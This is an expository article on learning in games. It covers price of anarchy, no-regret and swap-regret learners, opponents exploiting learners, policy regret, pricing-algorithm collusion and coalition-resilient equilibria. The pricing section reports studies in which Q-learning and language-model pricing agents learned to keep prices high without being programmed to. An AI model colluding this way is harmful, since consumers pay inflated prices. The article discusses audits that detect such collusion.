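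A total cost within the bound can still be very bad for each player. Suppose ten drivers choose between two roads and all take the same one. Each is delayed by 10, for a total cost of 100, which is only twice the optimum of 50. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues point out in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) that every driver could have guaranteed an average delay of 5.5 by tossing a coin. The example shows that the bound on total cost is loose, but low-regret drivers could not keep crowding together. Whatever the other nine do, one of the roads has at most 4.5 of them on average, so a driver who always took that road would have had an average delay of at most 5.5. A low-regret driver's average delay is therefore at most 5.5 plus the driver's regret.

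### Actions that are always worse

An action is strictly dominated if some other action is better whatever the other players do. Piliouras and colleagues show that no-regret learners can play strictly dominated actions in every round. For example, two drivers each choose between two roads. The delay on each road equals the number of cars on it, and either driver can add a pointless detour that takes another 0.4. Both drivers add the detour in every round. In odd rounds, the first driver takes road 1 and the second takes road 2, and in even rounds they swap roads.

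Each driver is delayed by 1.4 every round. A driver who always took road 1 without the detour would share it with the other driver half of the time and have an average delay of 1.5. So neither driver has any regret, and the pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The total delay is 1.4 times the optimum, so the price-of-anarchy bound holds too. The waste shows up as swap regret, because replacing "road 1 with detour" with "road 1" would save 0.4 every time, and likewise for road 2.

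Piliouras and colleagues design learners to produce this pattern. Each learner stores a schedule of actions and a list of the costs it expects. It follows the schedule while the costs match, and switches permanently to a standard no-regret algorithm as soon as they don't. Its regret per round therefore vanishes against any opponent, but in self-play it wastes 0.4 per round forever.

Ordinary algorithms don't follow this kind of wasteful schedule. Under multiplicative weights, the weight of each road with the detour shrinks by a constant factor every round relative to the same road without it, so the probability of choosing the detour goes to zero. But the construction shows that knowing only that a set of programs has low regret isn't enough to rule out a wasteful schedule. Collusion by pricing algorithms raises the same problem.

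A slightly stricter test may not help either. Gradient-based learners approach semicoarse correlated equilibria, a stricter class than coarse correlated equilibria but a looser one than correlated equilibria. Piliouras and colleagues give an example of one in which 20% of play goes to an action that is always 0.2 points worse than another. The example does not settle whether gradient-based learners would ever reach that equilibrium.

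### Chaos with low swap regret

Low swap regret rules out dominated actions in the long run, but it doesn't make play predictable. In the Lorenz example from Andrade and colleagues, play is chaotic even though ordinary regret vanishes. Piliouras and colleagues found a six-player game with two actions per player in which replicator dynamics is chaotic even though each player's total swap regret stays below a constant.

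When a player has only two actions, low regret implies low swap regret, because the gain from swapping the two actions throughout equals the gain from always playing the first plus the gain from always playing the second. Under replicator dynamics, a player who starts by playing each action with probability 50% never has more than $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) points of total regret, so its swap regret never exceeds twice that.

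The six players consist of three pairs of twins, and the chaos lasts only if both twins in each pair start with exactly the same strategy. In simulations where the twins' starting strategies differed by about 0.00001, the differences grew until the twins played differently. Four players then settled on single actions while the other two kept cycling, and tiny changes in the starting point determined which cycle they ended up in. Chaos is therefore unlikely to persist in this game, but the outcome may still be unpredictable. Neither chaos nor unpredictability necessarily leads to high costs, and if the game is smooth, the bound on average cost still applies.

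### Which equilibria attract learners?

The price of anarchy counts every equilibrium, including those that learners would never reach. In the game with three drivers and six roads, if the other two drivers take their short routes with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, a driver's long route costs $2(q_1 + q_2)$ more than the short one. This difference is 0.04 when both probabilities are 1%, and it grows as drivers take their short routes more often. Replicator dynamics leads to the optimum from any starting point where every driver sometimes takes the short route.

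Piliouras and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is also unstable in another standard game used to show that 5/2 is exact. Small changes to the costs can make such an equilibrium stable, but learners would rarely reach it. If the three drivers' short routes each cost 0.04 more, drivers would settle on the long routes only if they were already taking them about 99% of the time. The bound of 5/2 is too pessimistic for ordinary learners in these games. It is still the right bound for no-regret learners in general, because learners with a stored schedule could stay on the long routes forever without regret.

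Some bad outcomes are stable, so instability is not a general protection against them. *The Invisible Hand of Stability* (2026), a set of seminar slides, gives the example of agents who send jobs to a shared computer. If they all send too many, the machine spends most of its time switching between jobs, but any agent who alone sends fewer does slightly worse. This is a strict equilibrium, meaning that every player loses by changing strategy alone, and strict equilibria attract learners who start nearby.

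In *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, So and Ma (2025) define a form of stability that applies to many learning rules. They prove that if a mixed equilibrium and the strategies around it are stable in this sense, no joint change of strategy would make every player better off, with one qualification discussed below. Under the same condition, learners who move in small steps towards a slightly randomized best response can approach the equilibrium at a rate of $T^{-1/2}$.

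Two drivers each choose between two roads by coin toss, and the delay on a road equals the number of drivers on it. Each driver's delay averages 1.5, though both could have a delay of 1 by taking different roads. This equilibrium isn't stable in this sense, because if one driver starts to favour road 1, the other does better on road 2, which gives the first more reason to take road 1.

However, the result doesn't account for any part of a player's payoff that the player can't influence. Take matching pennies with stakes of 1 point, and give each player 10 extra points whenever the other shows heads. The bonus doesn't change what either player wants to do, so learning proceeds as before. The players average 5 points each in equilibrium, but if both always showed heads, they would get 11 and 9. We can therefore infer little from stability about harm that players do to each other without affecting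 their own incentives.

Many applications have continuous actions, such as prices or the parameters of a neural network. *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls an equilibrium strategically robust if it remains one after every sufficiently small change to the slopes of the players' payoffs. The paper proves that such an equilibrium is at a corner of the set of possible actions, and that any small move away from it lowers the player's payoff in proportion to the size of the move.

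Suppose the law caps two sellers' prices at 10, and each would earn more if it could charge above the cap. Both would still charge 10 if demand changed slightly. But if a seller's best price is 7, its profit curve is flat at that price, so even a tiny change in the curve's slope there moves the best price.

Lotidis and colleagues then study a family of learning algorithms that includes multiplicative weights and common gradient methods, with a constant learning rate and noisy information about payoffs. If the players start close enough to a strategically robust equilibrium, they converge to it with high probability, whichever algorithm in the family they use. This can fail when the equilibrium isn't robust. In one example, an equilibrium at a corner attracts learners from every starting point under one algorithm and from none under another. Robustness here means resistance to small errors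 in the payoffs, not protection against an opponent who plays to win. Strict equilibria in finite games are robust in this sense, and they can be bad for everyone.

### Costs with a negative intercept

The proof of the 5/2 bound requires $b \geq 0$, which Piliouras and colleagues argue excludes realistic cases. Suppose a machine takes 1 second for its first job and 2 seconds for each later one because it needs resetting. The total time for $x$ jobs is $2x - 1$ seconds, so $b = -1$, even though the total is positive for one or more jobs.

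When they allow negative intercepts, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even with two players. In this game, each cell gives the cost that both players pay:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 3 | 2 |
| Row plays B | 1 | 3 |

The two outcomes that cost 1 and 2 are both strict equilibria. If the players start from random strategies and follow replicator dynamics, they reach the worse one about 26% of the time, so their average cost is 1.26 times the optimum. Subtracting 0.99 from every cost doesn't change how the players behave, but the two equilibria then cost 0.01 and 1.01. This raises the price of anarchy from 2 to 101, and the average cost from 1.26 to 27 times the optimum.

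This example falls outside Roughgarden's stated assumption, so it doesn't refute his bound. But anyone who fits a straight line to measured delays should check the intercept before relying on 5/2. The example also shows that a ratio is informative only if zero cost has a real meaning. The worse equilibrium costs each player 1 more than the better one in both versions of the game, even though the ratios differ.

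### Large populations and large steps

The equilibrium bounds are lower when there are so many drivers that no single one noticeably affects the delays. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, derives a tight bound of 4/3 for straight-line delays from an example by Arthur Pigou. One road always takes an hour, and the other takes $x$ hours if a fraction $x$ of the drivers use it. Everybody takes the second road because it never takes more than an hour. If half of them took the first road instead, the average time would fall from 60 minutes to 45, a ratio of 4/3. If the second road takes $x^p$ hours, the same calculation gives the worst ratio for delays that are polynomials of degree $p$ with non-negative coefficients. This ratio grows only like $p/\ln p$.

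Piliouras and colleagues contrast this with what multiplicative weights can do on two identical roads. There are $N$ drivers, and if a fraction $x$ of them takes a road, its delay is $(Nx)^p$. The equilibrium is an equal split, which is also the optimum. From one day to the next, the fraction on the first road changes according to

$$\frac{x_{t+1}}{1-x_{t+1}} = \frac{x_t}{1-x_t}\, e^{-a\left[x_t^p - (1-x_t)^p\right]}$$

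where $a$ is approximately the learning rate times $N^p$. Near the equal split, each day multiplies the distance from it by $1 - ap/2^p$. If $a$ is above $2^{p+1}/p$, the drivers overshoot by more each day, and from almost every starting point they end up in a two-day cycle. For $p = 4$, the limit is 8. At $a = 10$, more than 99% of drivers crowd onto one road one day and onto the other the next, and the total delay is about 15 times the optimum. As $a$ grows, the ratio approaches $2^p$:

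| Degree $p$ | Worst equilibrium in any network | Two-road cycle with very large steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 16 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 1,024 |

Gradient descent can overshoot too. In another two-road example, the share of drivers on the first road goes from 10% to 70% to 90% and back to 10%. Li and Yorke proved that if a continuous rule for updating a single number has a three-step cycle, it also has cycles of every other length, and starting points from which the number never settles into any cycle. The learning rate in this example is 1, and the equilibrium would become stable at any rate below 0.4.

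These results don't contradict the bound for no-regret learners, because learners in the two-day cycle have high regret. A driver who always took the same road would find it nearly empty every other day and spend about half as long in traffic. The regret bound for multiplicative weights applies to learning rates up to 1 when payoffs are between 0 and 1, which corresponds to values of $a$ below 0.7. The limit $2^{p+1}/p$ is at least 4.

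Small steps restore the guarantee but slow the learning. The learning rate has to suit the worst possible congestion, which may be far worse than what drivers normally see. According to Piliouras and colleagues, if steps shrink at the usual rate, learners on a network with $m$ parallel roads need on the order of $m^{2p}$ rounds before their regret is small compared with the equilibrium cost. With ten roads and $p = 4$, that is 100 million rounds, ignoring constants, or about 270,000 years at one round a day.

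A designer who knows the number of drivers and the delay curve can do much better. On the two roads with $p = 4$, drivers who start near the equal split converge fastest when $a$ is 4. But $a$ grows with the fourth power of traffic, so if traffic then rises by 20% and drivers keep the same learning rate, $a$ rises from 4 to above 8 and the equal split becomes unstable.

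## Can a patient opponent exploit a learner that has no regret?

A learner with no regret earns nearly as much as its best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves. An opponent who knows how the learner learns can choose its moves so that no single action does well. In some games, this earns the opponent far more than openly committing to its best strategy would. Low swap regret prevents this in simple repeated games. But neither kind of regret accounts for how the opponent would have reacted if the learner had played differently.

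### An exploit in two phases

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) constructs a game in which an opponent profits from the learner's long memory. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff, then the learner's. Any small positive number could replace 0.1.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
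| Opponent plays Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent gains only when it plays Down and the learner plays Right, but the learner's best reply to Down is Mid. Suppose the opponent commits to playing Up with probability $p$. The learner then earns an average of $1.1p - 1$ from Left, $1 - 2p$ from Mid and 0 from Right. If $p$ is below 1/2, the learner plays Mid and the opponent loses 2. If $p$ is between 1/2 and 10/11, the learner plays Right and the opponent averages $2 - 4p$, which is at most 0. If $p$ is higher, the learner plays Left and the opponent gets 0. The opponent's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

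Now suppose they play a million rounds and the learner uses multiplicative weights. Once one action's record is well ahead of the others', the algorithm plays it almost every time. The opponent plays Up for the first half and Down for the second:

| Rounds | Opponent | Learner | What Left, Mid and Right would have earned so far | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 500,000 | Up | Left | 50,000, −500,000 and 0 | 0 |
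| Next 50,000 | Down | Left | 0, −450,000 and 0 | 0 |
| Last 450,000 | Down | Right | −450,000, 0 and 0 | 900,000 |

Mid is the best reply throughout the second half, but its record is so bad by then that it takes all 500,000 rounds to recover. The opponent earns about 0.9 a round, or about 0.87 if we include the time the learner takes to settle on Left, when the opponent loses 2 points each time the learner chooses something else. With a smaller number in place of 0.1 and enough rounds, the opponent's average approaches 1.

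The learner breaks even. It gains 50,000 from Left in the first half, loses the same amount before it abandons Left, and then gets nothing from Right. Playing only Mid or only Right would also have earned 0, and playing only Left would have lost 450,000, so the learner has no regret. But if it had played Mid whenever it played Right, it would have earned 450,000 more, so its swap regret is 0.45 a round.

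The same plan works against any "mean-based" algorithm, one that rarely plays an action whose total past payoff is clearly below the best action's. The most common no-regret algorithms are mean-based, but some others are not. Some games are safe for any no-regret learner. In a zero-sum game, the learner averages at least the value of the game in the long run, so the opponent can't beat its own Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues prove that the opponent also can't beat that value when the learner has only two actions, because low regret then implies low swap regret.

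### Why low swap regret caps the opponent

To see how swap regret limits the opponent, sort the rounds by the learner's action. Let $\beta_b$ be the share of rounds in which the learner played $b$, and $\alpha^b$ the opponent's average strategy in those rounds. Let $\rho_b$ be how much more the learner would have earned in each of them, on average, from the best replacement for $b$. The learner's swap regret per round is then

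$$r = \sum_b \beta_b\,\rho_b$$

If $r$ is zero, every action $b$ that the learner used is a best response to $\alpha^b$. The opponent could have committed to $\alpha^b$ and received the same reply, so its average payoff in the rounds where the learner played $b$ is at most its Stackelberg value $S$. This holds for each of the learner's actions, so the opponent's overall average payoff is also at most $S$.

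If $r$ is small but positive, $b$ may fall short of a best response by $\rho_b$. Hartline shows that this slack raises what the opponent can earn by at most a constant times $\rho_b$. The reason is that the opponent's best payoff is the solution of a linear program in which the slack appears in a single constraint. For some constant $C$ that depends on the game,

$$\text{opponent's average} \le \sum_b \beta_b\,(S + C\rho_b) = S + Cr$$

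In the example, $C$ is 2. Playing Right is within $\rho$ of a best response only if $1 - 2p \le \rho$, in which case the opponent's payoff, $2 - 4p$, is at most $2\rho$. With a swap regret of 0.45, the opponent can therefore get up to 0.9 a round, which is what it got.

A standard construction by Blum and Mansour turns any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. The learner runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each action. The copy for Right weights each round by the learner's probability of playing Right in it, so it learns mainly from rounds when the learner is likely to play Right. The learner sets its action probabilities so that they stay the same if it picks a copy at random with those probabilities and plays the action that copy selects. When the opponent switches to Down and the learner moves to Right, the copy for Right has given little weight to the earlier rounds,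 in which Mid did badly. Mid now earns 1 a round, so the copy soon moves to Mid, and the opponent then loses 2 a round.

With three actions and a million rounds, this method's swap regret is at most about 0.007 a round, so the opponent in the example can average at most about 0.015. However, with $k$ actions, the learner needs about $k$ times as many rounds to reach a given bound on swap regret as to reach the same bound on ordinary regret.

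*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that a learner without low swap regret is exploitable in some game. If an algorithm has a total swap regret of $R$ on some sequence of payoffs, one can build a game in which the opponent's actions give the learner exactly those payoffs, and the opponent receives half of what the learner would gain in each round by making the best swap. The opponent then earns $R/2$ over the sequence. Its Stackelberg value is at most 0, because a learner who best-responds cannot gain from any swap. Similarly, in the game in the table, the opponent's payoff when the learner plays Right is twice what the learner would gain by switching to Mid.

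The proof uses a game designed around the algorithm's weakness, so it doesn't imply that opponents can exploit the algorithm in most games. But a developer who wants the cap to hold in every game of this kind has to ensure that the algorithm has low swap regret.

The opponent may still gain from committing to a strategy, as the leader did in the earlier coin-toss example. Against any no-regret learner, an opponent can get almost its Stackelberg value by playing one fixed strategy, as long as none of the learner's actions is redundant. Against two learners, the opponent may get less. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) describes a game in which the opponent gets 0 in every Nash equilibrium between the learners. But the learners can have no swap regret and still cycle through three outcomes that pay the opponent 0, 0 and −1.

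### Slow protection and hidden types

The constant $C$ can be very large. In an example of Hartline's, the opponent earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner earns $\varepsilon$ if the opponent plays Up and the learner plays Right, and 0 otherwise. The opponent's Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner prefers Right whenever there is any chance of Up. But if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the learner loses only 0.01 when it plays Left against Up, so a swap regret of 0.005 a round lets the opponent average 0.5. To hold the opponent's average to 0.01, the learner needs a swap regret of 0.0001 a round. If it has set its learning rate for payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees a regret that low only after about 550 million rounds.

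Stronger conditions are necessary when the learner has private information, called its type, that changes from round to round, such as how much a bidder values today's item. Suppose a buyer's value for an item is 1 or 2 with equal probability each round. A seller who posts a fixed price earns at most 1 a round on average, either by always selling at 1 or by selling half the time at 2. Hartline reports that Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that a seller can manipulate a mean-based buyer to extract the buyer's full value, which here would average 1.5 a round.

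Mansour and colleagues show that in some games the opponent can still beat its Stackelberg value even when the learner runs a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each type. They propose polytope swap regret, a stricter measure based on swaps between whole plans, where a plan specifies what the learner does for each type. Swapping plans can replace the same action with different ones, depending on what the learner would have done as another type.

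Low polytope swap regret restores the cap on the opponent's payoff. Mansour and colleagues didn't know whether it was also necessary, but they proved that a weaker condition is. Their algorithm becomes slow as the number of types grows, because it keeps track of every plan, meaning every way to assign an action to each type. With three actions and ten types, there are 59,049 plans. Low swap regret is also not enough in games where each player moves several times per round.

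### Counting the opponent's reactions

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which mutual cooperation pays each player 0.6 and mutual defection pays each 0.2. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move.

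A learner that always defects earns 0.2 a round from the second round on. It has no regret, because cooperating with an opponent who defects would have earned less. But a learner that always cooperates against the same opponent earns 0.6 a round and has high regret, because regret is calculated as if the opponent would have kept cooperating if the learner had defected.

Policy regret corrects this by comparing the learner's payoff with what a fixed strategy would have earned after the opponent had reacted to it. If $f_t$ is the opponent's response in round $t$ to all of the learner's strategies so far, then

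$$R_T^{\text{policy}} = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u_1(\pi, f_t(\pi, \dots, \pi)) - u_1(\pi_t, f_t(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_t)) \right]$$

Against tit-for-tat, the constant defector has a policy regret of about 0.4 a round.

No learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent. One possible opponent cooperates forever if the learner's first move is to cooperate, and defects forever otherwise. Another does the reverse. The learner has to make its first move before it can tell which opponent it faces, and one of the two will punish that move in every later round.

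Most positive results therefore assume that the opponent reacts only to the learner's last few strategies. Liu and colleagues argue that this is too restrictive for repeated games, because one early move can change what both players do for a long time. They assume instead that players behave similarly after similar histories. Their version of policy regret is hard to minimize, and one of their algorithms relies on an outside routine to solve the optimization problem. In experiments on games such as the stag hunt, where both players do best if they cooperate, learners that minimized this regret reached more cooperative outcomes.

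### Adaptive opponents in Markov games

In a Markov game, the learner typically plays many episodes of $H$ steps each. Playing a precomputed equilibrium doesn't exploit a weak opponent, so *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) asks whether a learner can do as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight. It uses ordinary regret, which compares the learner with that best strategy while holding the opponent's strategy in each episode fixed. The opponent's strategy can depend on earlier moves in the same episode, so this regret accounts for the opponent's reactions within an episode but not from one episode to the next.

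If the learner sees only the opponent's actions, its regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes until that number is exponential in $H$. This can happen even if the opponent never changes its strategy. For example, the opponent could reward one particular sequence of moves at the end of the episode and give no hint before then, like a combination lock. With 30 steps and two actions per step, the learner would have about a billion sequences to try. A similar lower bound holds for an opponent who picks at random from only $H$ strategies, each of which depends only on the current step and state.

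The problem becomes easier if the opponent reveals its strategy after each episode. The learner can then calculate how other strategies would have done. Against the best strategy that looks only at the current step and state, its regret after $K$ episodes is about

$$\sqrt{H^4 S^2 A K}$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of joint actions. With ten steps, ten states and three actions per player, it takes about 900 million episodes to bring the average regret down to 0.1 in a game that pays up to 10 per episode, ignoring constants and logarithms.

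Regret can also grow like $\sqrt{K}$ when the learner competes with strategies that use the whole history of the episode, if the opponent has only a small set of strategies. If the opponent has many, the exponential lower bound applies again. Liu, Wang and Jin prove this with a game in which only the last step counts, and the learner scores by matching the opponent's action. In each episode, the opponent draws a random sequence of moves, so any learner matches half of the time. But some strategy, chosen in hindsight, recognizes each past sequence from its opening moves and always matches its last move. The learner's regret is high only because it is compared with a strategy fitted to the data in hindsight, so the lower bound isn't evidence of bad play here.

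These results concern how much experience a learner needs. Achieving low regret can also require superpolynomial computation, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomized algorithm. This is true even when the learner knows the rules and the opponent chooses from a small known set of strategies and reveals each choice.

Policy regret is harder still to control. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, prove that limiting the opponent's memory isn't enough. Even an opponent that reacts only to the learner's current strategy, and always in the same way, may react to two nearly identical strategies in unrelated ways. The learner may then have to try every strategy, and with ten steps, ten states and three actions, there are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ deterministic ones. Seeing the opponent's strategy after each episode doesn't help in general,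 because it doesn't reveal how the opponent would have reacted to other strategies.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume the opponent is consistent, meaning that if two of the learner's strategies agree at some step and state, the opponent behaves the same way there against both. The learner can then predict reactions to strategies it hasn't tried, and its policy regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes. With three actions for each player and the same game size as before, reaching an average policy regret of 0.1 takes about 2.7 billion episodes. If the opponent remembers several episodes, the learner also has to change strategy rarely, because after each change the opponent is still reacting partly to the old strategy.

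Nguyen-Tang and Arora consider consistency natural for opponents who pursue their own interests and aren't simply malicious. But consistency excludes many opponents who plan ahead. Such an opponent bases its move partly on what the learner will do at later states, so its move may change even when the learner's behaviour at the current state doesn't.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) replaces consistency with smoothness and allows part of the state to be hidden. Smoothness means that a small change in how the learner seems likely to act, given what the opponent has seen, changes the opponent's response only slightly. Policy regret again grows like $\sqrt{T}$, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate. But an exact best-responder may not be smooth. In the game with Up and Down, the best reply jumps from Mid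 to Right when the probability of Up passes 1/2. The guarantees for policy regret therefore suit opponents who adapt in regular ways better than opponents who set out to mislead.

### Pricing algorithms and collusion

Two sellers who let algorithms set their prices are in a repeated game much like the prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if both charge high prices, but each would gain in the short run by undercutting the other. Hartline reviews evidence that some algorithms learn to keep prices high. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues in 2020, Q-learning agents who could see the previous round's prices learned a pattern like tit-for-tat. Nobody had programmed them to collude, so inspecting their code would have revealed no intent to do so. In 2024, Fish and colleagues observed similar behaviour in pricing algorithms built on language models.

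Prices can also rise by mistake. Simple Q-learning predicts a price's future results from its past results, even though the rival's price keeps changing. In a simulation by Asker and colleagues, agents reached competitive prices when they saw what every price would have earned, but ended up charging more when they saw only the results of the price they had chosen.

According to Hartline, the legal theory of collusion focuses on explicit agreements, which such algorithms don't need. Hartline and colleagues have proposed that regulators audit sellers' swap regret instead. If a seller keeps its price high only because it expects retaliation, it could have earned more in many individual rounds by undercutting, so its swap regret is high. A seller can comply without its rivals' cooperation by using a low-swap-regret algorithm, and the auditor needs sales data but not the source code.

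Ordinary regret would be a weaker test, because a rival could manipulate a no-regret learner into outcomes that are worse for consumers. Policy regret would be a poor test of competition, because charging a high price may minimize it against a rival who punishes price cuts. The cooperation that earned 0.6 in the prisoner's dilemma is good for the players, but if the players are sellers, their customers pay higher prices.

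The audit has to allow for private information, since a seller may know that demand is high on some days and charge more then. An audit based on swap regret does this by taking the rounds in which the seller used a given price and comparing that price with the alternatives over those rounds alone. A seller whose price changes reveal private knowledge passes only if it used that knowledge well.

The number of observations required could be a serious obstacle. The original test passes sellers whose regret is below a target and fails those whose regret is more than twice the target. Suppose there are ten possible prices up to a maximum of 1, the seller tries each at least 1% of the time, and the target is 0.05. The bound on the number of rounds required is then about 400 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. A later version relaxes some of the test's assumptions, including the minimum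 rate at which the seller must try each price.

The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's costs either, so the test uses whichever cost makes the seller's regret lowest. As a result, a seller that charges high prices can pass. Suppose that, given the rival's price, a seller who charges $p$ sells to a fraction $1 - p$ of customers. If each unit costs it 0.1, its best price is 0.55. If it charges 0.7 instead, it looks exactly like a competitive seller with a cost of 0.4. Hartline and colleagues found false negatives of this kind in simulations of Q-learning.

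Even an accurate audit doesn't ensure low prices unless every seller passes it. In some markets, if one seller commits to a high price, the others do best by setting fairly high prices too. These followers pass the audit because they have low swap regret. The leader fails it, but its data could equally come from a seller who doesn't know how to set prices.

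## What if opponents collude or teammates fail?

The example of three players who name one another showed that two players may gain by deviating together from a Nash equilibrium. A deviation may also hurt players who did not deviate. Neither problem arises in a two-player zero-sum game, because there is nobody to collude with and a player can hurt the other only by gaining. Both problems can be serious with three or more players, or in a team that depends on every member.

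### Two against one

Three players each show heads or tails. If one shows a different side from the other two, that player pays 1 to each of them. If all three match, nobody pays. Suppose two players toss fair coins. Whichever side the third player shows, that player has a 1/4 chance of being the odd one out and losing 2, a 1/2 chance of matching exactly one other player and gaining 1, and a 1/4 chance of matching both and gaining nothing. The third player's average payoff is 0 either way, so all three tossing fair coins is a Nash equilibrium, with an average payoff of 0 for everyone.

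Now suppose two players secretly agree to show the same side, which they choose each round with one shared coin toss. The third player is the odd one out half of the time, so it loses 1 a round on average and the other two gain 0.5 each. After ten rounds in which the other two always matched, the third player could be fairly sure they were colluding, since independent coin tosses produce such a run about once in a thousand times. But it would still lose 1 a round on average unless it left the game.

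The colluders need their shared coin. If they always showed heads, the third player would learn to show heads too and lose nothing. If they randomized separately, the third player would have a reply that averages at least 0, whatever their probabilities. Each player therefore gets at least 0 in every Nash equilibrium, and since the payoffs add up to 0, each gets exactly 0. A player's security value is −1, because its opponents might share a coin.

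### Resilience and immunity

In 2006, Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern proposed equilibria that also withstand group deviations. Let $\pi$ be the players' strategies and let $\tau$ stand for any other strategies. Then $\pi$ is $k$-resilient if no coalition $K$ of at most $k$ players can deviate in a way that makes all its members better off, that is, if there is no $\tau$ with

$$u_i(\tau_K, \pi_{-K}) > u_i(\pi) \quad \text{for all } i \in K$$

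A Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient. A stronger version of resilience requires that no coalition can deviate in a way that benefits even one of its members. This makes sense if one player may control the others, as when someone hijacks several computers in a network.

Resilience concerns the players who deviate, and immunity concerns everybody else. The strategies are $t$-immune if no group $T$ of at most $t$ players can make anyone outside the group worse off:

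$$u_i(\tau_T, \pi_{-T}) \ge u_i(\pi) \quad \text{for all } i \notin T$$

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) illustrates the difference with a bargaining game. If all agents stay at the table, each gets 2. If any leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Staying is $k$-resilient for every $k$, because no agent can get more than 2 by joining a coalition that deviates. But it isn't even 1-immune, since a single agent who leaves reduces everyone else's payoff from 2 to 0. If every agent leaves by mistake 1% of the time, leaving becomes the better choice once there are 70 agents. Everyone leaving is also an equilibrium. Each agent then gets only 1, but gets it whatever the others do, and no coalition gains by staying unless it includes everyone.

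A $(k,t)$-robust equilibrium combines resilience and immunity. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2018) defines it as a $t$-immune equilibrium in which no coalition of $k$ players can gain by deviating, whatever $t$ others do, even with their help. This is stricter than requiring resilience and immunity separately. When all three players in the coin game toss fair coins, a single player who deviates can't gain or change anyone else's average payoff, so the equilibrium is both 1-resilient and 1-immune. But if one player always shows heads, another can gain 0.5 a round by doing the same, so the equilibrium is not (1,1)-robust.

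Such equilibria often don't exist. Halpern notes that existence is guaranteed only for $k = 1$ and $t = 0$, the case of ordinary Nash equilibrium. The coin game has no 2-resilient equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium gives each player 0, but any two players can get at least 0.5 each by both showing the side that the third shows less often.

It can also be hard to tell whether a given game has a robust equilibrium. *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games* (Brenguier, 2013) studies infinitely long games in which each player's payoff is their long-run average reward. If strategies can use both randomness and memory, no algorithm can decide the question for every game, even with three players and no coalitions. For deterministic strategies an algorithm exists, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP. The paper also relaxes immunity to let deviators lower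 each non-deviator's payoff by up to a chosen amount $r$. In the bargaining game, staying meets this condition for $r = 2$, but a bound that loose gives no protection.

### Replacing a trusted mediator

Robust equilibria exist in more games if the players have a trusted mediator, like the traffic light that signaled two drivers when to go. In Byzantine agreement, a classic problem in distributed computing, a general wants to attack or retreat, and up to $t$ of the $n$ soldiers, possibly including the general, are traitors. All loyal soldiers must make the same decision, and if the general is loyal, they must do what the general wants. This is easy with a mediator, because the general sends the decision to the mediator, who relays it to everyone else.

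Without a mediator, loyal soldiers cannot be guaranteed to agree on a plan if a third or more of the soldiers may be traitors. Suppose a general and two lieutenants include one traitor. A loyal lieutenant hears "attack" from the general, but the other lieutenant reports having heard "retreat". The loyal lieutenant can't tell whether the general gave two different orders or the other lieutenant is lying. Signed orders would help, because a lying lieutenant could not forge the general's signature.

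The same difficulty limits when players can replace a mediator by talking among themselves. These are the numbers of players needed to preserve a $(k,t)$-robust equilibrium:

| What the players have | Players needed | $k=1$, $t=0$ | $k=1$, $t=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages only | More than $3k+3t$ | 4 | 7 |
| Private messages, known payoffs and a punishment | More than $2k+3t$ | 3 | 6 |
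| Broadcasts, with a small error allowed | More than $2k+2t$ | 3 | 5 |
| Cryptography, with a small error allowed | More than $k+3t$ | 2 | 5 |
| Cryptography and public keys, with a small error allowed | More than $k+t$ | 2 | 3 |

A punishment is behavior that leaves every player worse off than in equilibrium, even if up to $k+t$ players don't take part. Players can threaten to use it if they catch someone cheating during the conversation. Abraham and colleagues prove that with three players this threat doesn't work in general if the conversation must end by a fixed round, because at some point it no longer deters cheating. They also show that the first four thresholds can't be lowered for all games, though some games need fewer players. Two drivers without a traffic light could therefore use cryptography to draw their joint action themselves, with a small error. But if one of four players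 may be malicious, they generally need public keys to check who signed a message.

### Making collusion less attractive

If no equilibrium withstands every coalition, the players can look for one that gives coalitions as little reason to deviate as possible. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, choose a distribution $\sigma$ over joint actions that minimizes the largest average gain of any coalition $S$:

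$$\min_{\sigma} \; \max_{S} \; \max_{a'_S} \; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}\left[ u_i(a'_S, a_{-S}) - u_i(a) \right]$$

A solution always exists. The average is a natural measure if the members of a coalition can pay one another.

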